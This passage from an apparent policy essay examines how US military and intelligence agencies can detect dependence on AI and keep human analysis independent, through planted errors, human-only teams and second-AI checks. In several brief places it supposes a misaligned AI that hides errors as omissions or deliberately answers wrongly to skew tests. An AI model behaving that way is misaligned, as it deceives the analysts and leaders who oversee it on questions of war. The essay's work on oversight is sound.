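Changing models also creates a risk. Installing a new model can take minutes, but its users have to learn where it goes wrong. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the researcher Lauren Kahn expects a slightly higher risk of automation bias during the first months. People who have learned to look for Claude's typical mistakes may miss the different ones its replacement makes.

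The US military may not yet depend heavily on AI. In March Kahn described Claude on the classified networks as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an autonomous agent. In September an official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the AI to an inbox. People who still do most of a task themselves have probably kept more of the skill.

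### Ten signs of dependence

Some signs of dependence on AI come from the Pentagon's experience and from an essay by Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The others are inferences from what an independent check requires, and nobody has tested how well they predict failure. The timings are rough estimates.

| Group | Sign | When it appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
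| People | No current assessment written without AI | Within months of adoption | Inferred |
| People | Users trust either everything the AI produces or nothing | After its first serious error | Schneider, in *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea* |
| Evidence | Human sources reach analysts only through AI summaries | As soon as summaries become the default | Inferred |
| Evidence | Nearly all requests for new evidence start with the AI | Within months of adoption | Inferred |
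| Process | The agency doesn't know where it uses AI | Early, often before heavy dependence | Reported at the Pentagon |
| Process | Nobody can say what would prove the AI wrong | At the first disputed warning | Inferred |
| Process | Outages halt assessment | Late, and only if there is an outage | Inferred, though Michael feared it |
| Authority | Leaders ban a system but keep using it | Late | Reported at the Pentagon |
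| Authority | Dissent disappears | Gradually, over months or years | Reported in cases without AI |
| Authority | Leaders consult the AI in place of their analysts | Early under a distrustful leader, otherwise late | Schneider |

To look for the first sign, an agency could ask each desk for its latest assessment written entirely without AI. If that assessment is two years old, nobody on the desk has recently practised the whole job. This test can exaggerate the problem, because an analyst with 20 years of experience might still be able to do the job without AI. It can also miss the problem if the author of a recent assessment had already read the AI's conclusion.

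One official told Vincent about refusing to look at any product that staff had not run through AI at least once. The rule was meant to make staff learn the tools, and they could still write a first draft by hand. But an office that follows this rule will have no finished work made without AI to compare with the AI's work.

Schneider warns that users who lack experience in questioning an AI may trust it completely or not at all, and that a military that trusts nothing would be "dead in the water". A sudden swing between complete trust and none suggests that people can't tell the AI's good reports from its bad ones. The swing isn't conclusive evidence, since it may be wise to stop using a system after a serious error until someone finds the cause. But skilled analysts would soon be able to say which of its earlier reports they still believed, and why.

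Analysts can lose an independent check on the AI while still having access to the original evidence. Suppose a spy inside an enemy ministry reports that a mobilisation is a bluff, and analysts see only the AI's two-line summary. The spy's report no longer provides a check on the AI, even if the full text is one click away. Computer logs can show how often analysts open the original reports, though not whether they read them. A low rate for routine material means little, so the agency should look at the rate for the reports behind its most important warnings.

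An agency can also count how many of its requests for satellite images and questions for human sources began with a person's idea. If the AI suggests nearly all of them, it determines where analysts look as well as what they read. The count can understate the AI's influence if records credit its suggestions to the officers who approved them. It can also overstate that influence, since a good AI may suggest exactly what officers would have asked for anyway.

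When the dispute with Anthropic began, the Pentagon reportedly had to ask its commands how much they used Claude. Leaders who don't know this can't predict which work would stop in an outage. Such ignorance is common in large organisations and doesn't prove dependence, but leaders can discover it long before a crisis.

The simplest sign to check for in a meeting is that nobody can say what would prove the AI wrong. If the AI warns of an invasion within ten days, a capable analyst might say that a real invasion force would have moved its field hospitals forward by Friday. If nobody can name such a test, they are probably just deferring to the AI, although even a good analyst may struggle to name one for a question about an enemy's intentions. People can also name a test and never carry it out, so somebody should write it down and check the hospitals on Friday.

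An outage measures dependence more directly, but short ones are hard to interpret because analysts who expect the system back within an hour may sensibly wait for it. If a desk that normally finishes ten assessments a day finishes none during a three-day outage, it almost certainly can't work without AI at anything like the speed it needs. The agency may by then need years to rebuild the skill.

The military's use of Claude during the Iran war is also a sign of dependence, because leaders kept relying on a system they had called a risk to national security. But Hegseth's order allowed time for a transition, so this use did not violate it, and even a less dependent military might have refused to change its software in the first week of a war. An exception made after the deadline would be a stronger sign. Breaking Defense also mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's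 newer Mythos model despite the ban, apparently for its skill in cyber operations. The reported use suggests that the agency valued the model highly, but it is weak evidence of whether its analysts could assess a threat without it.

Fewer written objections may mean that analysts have started copying the AI, but they may also mean that the AI has improved. People can also keep quiet out of fear, as KGB officers did when they didn't believe the United States was planning an attack. Requiring a dissent in every report would hide this sign without solving the problem, because analysts would write objections they didn't mean.

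Leaders may also stop consulting people. Schneider argues that authoritarian rulers, who often distrust their own officers, may replace them with AI agents that exaggerate support for what the ruler already wants. An outsider might notice that analysts no longer brief the leader or receive questions from him or her. This can be harmless if the leader uses the AI to look up facts and still relies on people for judgments about the enemy.

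### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, the share of AI reports that reviewers reject or correct, is not on the list because a low rate may mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking the reports.

Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 AI reports each year, and its analysts never reject a correct one.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that are wrong | 20 | 60 |
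| Errors the analysts catch | 15 (75%) | 15 (25%) |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 45 |

If an AI becomes three times as likely to be wrong while the share of its errors that analysts catch and override falls from 75% to 25%, the override rate stays the same but nine times as many errors get through. A manager who sees only the override rate would conclude that nothing had changed. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, and a rising one could mean either a worse AI or more careful analysts.

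The agency can tell these explanations apart only if it knows how many errors there were to find. It rarely knows this for real reports, but it can add a known number of errors itself.

### Planting errors

Airport security has tested screeners with fake threats for more than two decades. A screener may never see a real bomb in their career, so the number of bombs found can't measure how carefully screeners look. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it.

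An intelligence agency could have a few people who work separately from the AI alter some of its reports. They might change the date on a photograph, add a missile brigade that isn't there, or delete an intercept in which crews talk about going home. The altered reports would go into the normal queue, and analysts would know that the agency plants errors but not where. The agency would also have to count how many sound reports analysts reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

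Suppose the analysts catch 30 of 40 planted errors in the first year and 10 of 40 in the second. Luck affects a score based on so few errors, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86% in the first year and 14% to 40% in the second (95% intervals). These ranges don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. The true fall is probably between 28 and 65 percentage points.

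A smaller fall would be harder to detect. If the analysts caught 26 of the 40 planted errors in the second year, the range would be about 50% to 78%, and the difference from the first year could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 75% to 65%, the agency would need to plant about 330 errors a year, so a test with 40 can reveal a large fall but not a slow decline.

The planted errors must also be equally hard to spot in both years, or the score may fall because the people planting them have become better at hiding them. If the difficulty hasn't changed, the agency could look for the cause by giving some analysts another set of altered reports and plenty of time to check them. If they again caught about three-quarters of the errors, haste was probably the problem. If they still caught only a quarter, they may lack the skill or the separate evidence to do better.

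An X-ray image usually contains what a screener needs to find the threat, but an analyst may have to look outside the AI's report to find an error. The overall score can hide a failure to do this. Suppose 10 of the 40 planted errors are contradictions within a report, 15 are false statements about a cited document, and 15 are omissions. Analysts who catch every contradiction and false statement but only 5 omissions will score 30 out of 40, yet they miss two-thirds of the omissions, which are the errors a misaligned AI would be most likely to use. Even a good score on omissions shows only that analysts can catch what a human colleague thought to leave out.

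Planted errors can be dangerous if people outside the test take them for real. In November 1979, a training scenario on a NORAD computer appeared on live displays as a large Soviet missile attack. An agency would need to keep a reliable record of every altered report and have someone outside the review team remove each one before it reached a commander. In a severe crisis, it might be safer to stop planting false warnings and use old reports in a separate exercise.

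### Testing a team without AI

Planted errors test how well people check an AI's work, but not whether they could produce their own assessment. To test that, the agency could give the same past crisis to two teams of similar skill, one with AI and one without. Both would get the raw images, intercepts and agents' reports in the order they originally arrived. Each team would then estimate the probability of statements now known to be true or false, such as "the rival will cross the border within a week".

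One way to score a team's accuracy is to count each statement as 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't, square the difference between that number and the probability the team gave, and average the results. A team that puts 80% on something that happens scores 0.04 on that statement. A perfect score is 0, and a team that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose the team with AI scores 0.12 after 3 hours. The human-only team scores 0.17 after 14 hours one year and 0.24 after 30 hours the next. It did worse than the AI team both times, but in the first year it could have given leaders a useful second opinion within a day. In the second year it took more than a day to do barely better than a coin toss. This decline matters more than the gap between the teams. A single crisis might suit one team, so the agency would need to compare them on several, including some in which no attack came.

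The past case must be unfamiliar to both teams and absent from the AI's training data. If the agency used NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983, the analysts would probably remember that no war followed, and the AI would have been trained on the histories, so both teams could score well from memory. If only the AI's training data included the outcome, the AI would look far better than it would be in a new crisis, and managers might decide they no longer needed the human team. If only the analysts knew the outcome, the agency would overestimate what they could do without AI.

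Suitable cases are hard to find. A crisis that never became public is the best choice, as long as nobody on either team worked on it and no developer trained the AI on the files. Events more recent than the AI's training data would also work, but analysts may remember them, and each new model is trained on more recent events. Changing the names and dates helps, though the AI might still identify the crisis from the pattern of events. The agency could show the AI the first few documents and ask which crisis they describe, but a misaligned AI might deliberately give a wrong answer.

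The files must also include the raw evidence. If an agency has kept only the AI's summaries of its recent crises, the human-only team will have nothing independent to read.

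## What could keep human analysis independent during a conflict?

An agency that wants its analysts able to work without AI has to save raw evidence and keep people in practice before a war starts, because it will struggle to recover lost evidence or skills once the war is under way. Nobody has published a test of these protections in an intelligence service at war, so the support for them comes mostly from laboratory studies, medicine and older military practice.

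### A protected human-only team

The most direct protection is a small team that never reads the AI's output. It would work from raw images, intercepts and agents' reports, and follow only the two or three questions whose answers could lead to war. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, so 25 analysts could keep five on duty at all hours.

The team should update its estimate on a fixed schedule, such as every six hours, so that leaders already have an independent estimate when the AI raises an alarm. The team then only has to work out what has changed since its last update. If it started work only after the alarm, leaders would have to wait for it. The team also needs direct access to allies' reports and a reserved share of satellite passes, perhaps one in twenty, because otherwise the AI's advice on what to photograph would still determine what the team could see.

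A small office with its own expertise can catch a mistake that larger agencies make. In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that might suit centrifuges for enriching uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's small intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion about the programme as a whole. The bureau was right, but the United States invaded five months later even though the estimate included its dissent. A team like this therefore also needs a guarantee that decision-makers will consider its views.

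The team's main drawback in a crisis is that it ties up 25 experienced analysts whom every other desk wants. Managers will borrow them one at a time unless only the head of the agency can reassign them, in writing. The team can also lose its independence in other ways, for example if a colleague mentions the AI's conclusion over lunch, or if an AI translates the intercepts the team reads. One-year postings would keep members in touch with the rest of the agency, and after five years 125 analysts would have practised working without AI.

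### Writing a judgment before seeing the AI's

Most analysts will work with AI, but they can still form their own opinion first. The software could hide the AI's assessment until the analyst has saved a probability estimate and the main reasons for it. The analyst would then read the AI's assessment and record any change of mind.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs on 199 people who made decisions about food with AI help. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an agency that chose software based on its analysts' preferences could remove this protection.

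Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. An agency could send every serious disagreement to a second analyst who has seen neither answer.

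Writing a short first judgment might take an analyst ten minutes. An agency could require one for each of a handful of strategic warnings, but with 1,000 targets a day it could require them only for a random sample. The exercise can become meaningless if tired analysts enter "roughly even chance" every time, so someone has to score the first judgments against later events. A first judgment also isn't independent if the analyst bases it on evidence the AI selected.

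### Practising with AI switched off

The US Navy has already had to bring back a skill that a machine replaced. In 1998 the Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) because GPS seemed to have made it unnecessary. In 2015 it began teaching the basics again, out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

A good navigator with a sextant can usually fix a ship's position to within a mile or two. This is far less precise than GPS, but the sextant is still a useful check because it can't be jammed. The navigator can also use it to detect a false GPS position when the receiver shows no sign of a fault, as long as the error is more than a few miles. Human analysts might similarly miss a slight exaggeration by an AI but notice an invented mobilisation.

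The Navy's precedent is less encouraging about how much skill a fallback requires. The Naval Academy restored a few hours of celestial navigation lessons where it had once taught a full course, so its graduates know the method but may not be quick at it. Navigators also all use the same stars, whose positions almanacs list years ahead, while analysts have to keep up with an enemy who changes commanders, codes and habits. A yearly refresher course would not be enough. The Navy could also learn from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, but an intelligence agency may not find another agency that kept the old skills.

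An analytic desk could reasonably spend one day a month, about 5% of its working time, answering a real question from raw files, to a real deadline, with every AI tool off. Nobody knows whether this is enough practice, because studies of deskilling in doctors disagree about how much skill people lose.

To test whether analysts can work without AI in a crisis, an agency with ten desks could switch it off at one of them for a single shift while a colleague outside the exercise watches the AI's alerts. Analysts can defeat the exercise by putting off hard work until the next day, and commanders will be tempted to cancel it during a war, when it is most useful. The exercise also doesn't test whether analysts notice the AI's mistakes, which the agency could test by planting errors in AI reports.

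### Labels on machine-made intelligence

The imagery agency NGA fills in its "machine-generated GEOINT" label automatically from the details of each product, according to Breaking Defense. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, hoped that leaders who saw the label would "possibly ask additional questions".

A broader rule, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Intelligence Community Directive 505, 2025), covers the other US agencies. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" what they receive. Agencies can omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security.

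Labeling reports that used AI takes almost no effort and can be done however fast a crisis moves, but the labels give a leader very little help in deciding whether to believe a report. As AI spreads, most reports will carry a label and readers will stop noticing it. Labels could be more useful if they showed whether the analyst reached a judgment before seeing the AI's and which original sources the analyst opened. Software could log both in the background.

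Labeling intelligence as AI-generated can also do harm. Israeli soldiers were less willing to approve a strike when they knew the intelligence came from an AI, so a label might lead a president to discount a correct warning. Some leaders may also never see a label. *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), from the University of Virginia institute NSDPI, reports researcher Rebecca Hersman's warning that decision-makers frustrated by secrecy about sources and methods may consult their own language models.

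### A standing duty to argue the other side

Some agencies give a person or an office the job of arguing against the prevailing view. Israeli military intelligence set up such an office after the surprise attack of 1973, and it still existed in 2023, when the army again failed to see an attack coming.

People may discount an objection when they know that someone was told to make it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which a member played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking. An agency should therefore look first for an analyst who really doubts the AI's assessment, and assign someone to argue against it only if it finds nobody.

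The dissenter also needs a way to add to the evidence. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, recommend regular challenges to commanders' reasoning, written records of how commanders reached their decisions, and a fallback that works without computers. Those records would be more useful if the dissenter could order one satellite pass or have one question put to a human source. Someone who suspects that an apparent invasion force is only on exercise could then ask for a photograph of its field hospitals.

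The duty to dissent has to apply both when the AI warns of an attack and when it doesn't. If the dissenter speaks up only after warnings, the agency will get better at rejecting false alarms but no better at noticing attacks that the AI missed. On days when the AI reports no threat, someone should have to make the best case that an attack is coming. This may take an hour, and it stops working once everyone treats it as a formality.

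### Can a second AI serve as the independent check?

A second AI is much cheaper than 25 analysts and can answer in minutes. But its agreement with the first AI is weaker evidence the more often the two make the same mistakes.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had similar errors even when different companies had built them.

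*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. If one AI issues a mistaken warning, a second AI grading that warning could therefore approve it partly because the second AI would have made the same error.

These studies used older models and exam-style questions, and some of the shared errors may come from questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. The 60% figure also can't be applied directly to a warning. If the only question is whether an attack is coming, two AIs that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often the second AI repeats the first one's false alarms.

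In the first section's invented example, the AI's alarm raises the probability of attack from 10% to 50%. The table adds a second AI with the same record, which confirms 90% of the true alarms.

| Second opinion | Share of the first AI's false alarms it repeats | Probability of attack if it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI, unrelated errors | 10% | 90% |
| Second AI, some shared errors | 30% | 75% |
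| Second AI, many shared errors | 60% | 60% |
| Second AI, nearly all errors shared | 90% | 50% |
| Human analysts who judge for themselves | 20% | 78% |

The human analysts confirm only 70% of the true alarms, so they are less accurate than any of these AIs. But if a second AI repeats more than about a quarter of the first AI's false alarms, the analysts' agreement is still better evidence that an alarm is true than the second AI's agreement.

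Two AIs can share errors because they learned from the same material. Developers train most large models on much of the same public text, and some train a new model on another model's answers. If many histories in that text describe how an army prepares for war, and the army has since changed its methods, every model may look for the old pattern.

Shared inputs can do as much damage, even if the two models have nothing else in common. Suppose half of the first AI's false alarms come from misleading evidence, such as decoy launchers that look real from space, and the second AI reads the same images. It will probably repeat all of those errors. Even if it repeats only 10% of the other false alarms, it repeats 55% of them overall, and its agreement raises the probability of attack to just 62%. Giving the second AI different evidence would often help more than buying it from a different company.

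A second AI is more useful for finding evidence against the first AI's analysis than for confirming that analysis. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out that AI can now test rival explanations on a scale that once took too much work. An agency could tell a second model to search the full files for anything that contradicts the first model's briefing. If it finds an intercept in which missile crews talk about going home, an analyst can listen to the recording and doesn't have to trust the second model. But if it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the files contain no contradictions.

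### What the rules require

A Defense Department official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That could be true even if everything the human knows about the enemy comes from one AI. US rules mostly cover who decides and who is accountable, and deal much less with whether the person deciding has any other source of information.

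Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the main standards for analysts. It requires them to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, consider plausible alternatives and identify signs that would change their judgment. An independent office hears complaints about bias, but analysts outside ODNI must usually go through their own agency first, which could take longer than the crisis lasts. The intelligence director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

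Directive 203 doesn't mention AI. An analyst who copied an AI's sources, probabilities and alternative explanations could appear to meet all nine of the directive's detailed standards. The Cipher Brief article proposes extending the standards to cover the data an AI used, the analyst's prompts and the reasons for choosing the model. This would help a reviewer retrace the work but wouldn't provide separate evidence.

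Besides the labels, Directive 505 requires regular audits of AI systems, and staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings. But permission to reject a finding is little use to an analyst who can't read the raw image. The directive's future is also uncertain, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration memorandum it builds on, along with "associated guidance".

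For the military, the best-known rule is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. They want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement, preserved records of the AI's reasoning, and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting.

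Closing this gap makes sense, but the review requirement would be hard to meet at wartime speed. At 1,000 targets a day, the 20 reviewers in the second section's example would have only 3.6 minutes per target at each of four stages. Without more reviewers or a limit on the number of targets, the rule could replace one quick approval with four.

Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He asked what would protect American and allied forces if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego, 2026).

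Other US policy pushes for speed. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 sets a target of deploying leading models within 30 days of their public release. The June order contains no such number. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for making the most advanced models available "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to update their procurement so they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers. In March, ODNI was already drafting a framework to speed AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

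Rapid adoption can conflict with the older safeguards. Under Directive 505, an intelligence agency must give at least 30 days' notice of a planned AI change that could seriously harm another agency's work. If a military intelligence agency had to field a model that required this notice within 30 days of the model's release, it would have to give notice on the release date, before anyone there had tested the model.

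The June order also has provisions that could help, including common testing methods and a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations. Training might reduce misplaced trust, though the experiment with West Point cadets could not establish that it does. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former official, sees the use of several suppliers as a hedge against dependence on one company. Horowitz, also a former official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

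The order forbids arrangements that would let a company switch off a system the military depends on, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to work without it. It also calls for agencies to share models and data. Sharing would save money, but it would also make agreement between agencies less informative.

Congress has come closest to addressing the loss of skill. The Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense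 Authorization*).

The main international initiative from the United States is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not. It applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems, and asks states to train personnel to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding and provides for no inspections, so a rival's endorsement is weak evidence that the rival is complying.

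### The case against human review

There is good evidence that when AI outperforms people, adding a person makes the result worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, the result Brittain-Hale and Soldaat emphasise. But on average it did worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

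How well people did with AI help depended heavily on whether they or the AI were better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with AI help reached only 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People seem to know when to overrule the AI if they are good at the task, but otherwise they overrule it when it is right.

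If AI becomes better than analysts at most intelligence work, human review would take time and could add mistakes. A commander who waits six hours for analysts to confirm a real attack may lose aircraft on the ground, or the war. This objection to human review is largely right for routine work such as counting lorries in satellite images. Once an agency has shown that its AI does such work more accurately than analysts, it should accept the AI's answers and check a random sample.

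The objection is weaker for a strategic warning, partly because nobody can show that the AI is better. A detection system can build up a track record over thousands of images, but even a long crisis may produce only a few warnings of war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data about war are scarce and that no system can remove the uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do next.

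The experiments also measured average accuracy with an AI that was not trying to mislead anyone. A human check on a war warning is like insurance in case the source has become untrustworthy. People buy fire insurance even though they lose money on it in most years, and a human team could similarly be worth having even if it did worse than the AI in every ordinary month. In the first section's example, the analysts' judgment mattered most when the AI had begun to raise the alarm regardless of the truth.

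An agency can also keep most of the AI's advantage by having a human-only team produce a separate estimate. In many of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then gave a single final one, so a bad human judgment could replace a good machine judgment. With a separate team, leaders receive both the AI's unaltered estimate and the human one. They could still combine the two badly, but they would at least see where the estimates differed.

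Waiting for human analysis does less harm if leaders prepare for it. A team that already updates its estimate every six hours adds little delay, and leaders can take reversible steps while they wait. CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where to authorise decision-support systems. They could agree at the same time how long they are prepared to wait for a human check.

A hypothetical calculation shows when independent human analysis is worth maintaining. Suppose a mistaken war would cause 10,000 units of harm. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.5% chance that the AI gives a false warning that would lead to such a war, and a 1% chance of a real attack.

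| Effect of keeping a human-only team | Calculation | Units per year |
|---|---|---|
| It stops 40% of the mistaken wars | 0.5% × 40% × 10,000 | 20 saved |
| It costs staff and satellite time | Assumed | 5 lost |
| It delays the response to a real attack | 1% × 500 | 5 lost |
| It talks leaders out of 20% of real warnings | 1% × 20% × 2,000 | 4 lost |

The team saves 20 units and costs 14, so it is worth keeping. It would not be worth keeping if the yearly chance of a disastrous false warning were below 0.35%. Leaders can't measure that chance, but they have reason to estimate it higher if they distrust the AI's aims, if the AI is new, or if an enemy is trying to deceive it.

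An independent team of analysts is clearly not worth the money in some cases. If missiles would land in ten minutes, analysts can't help, and the money is better spent on separate sensors such as radars and infrared satellites. Analysts who have only the same data as the AI would add delay and very little information. The money would also be better spent elsewhere if leaders had already decided to ignore the team, or if acting on a false warning would cost no more than a day's fuel for a few patrol aircraft.
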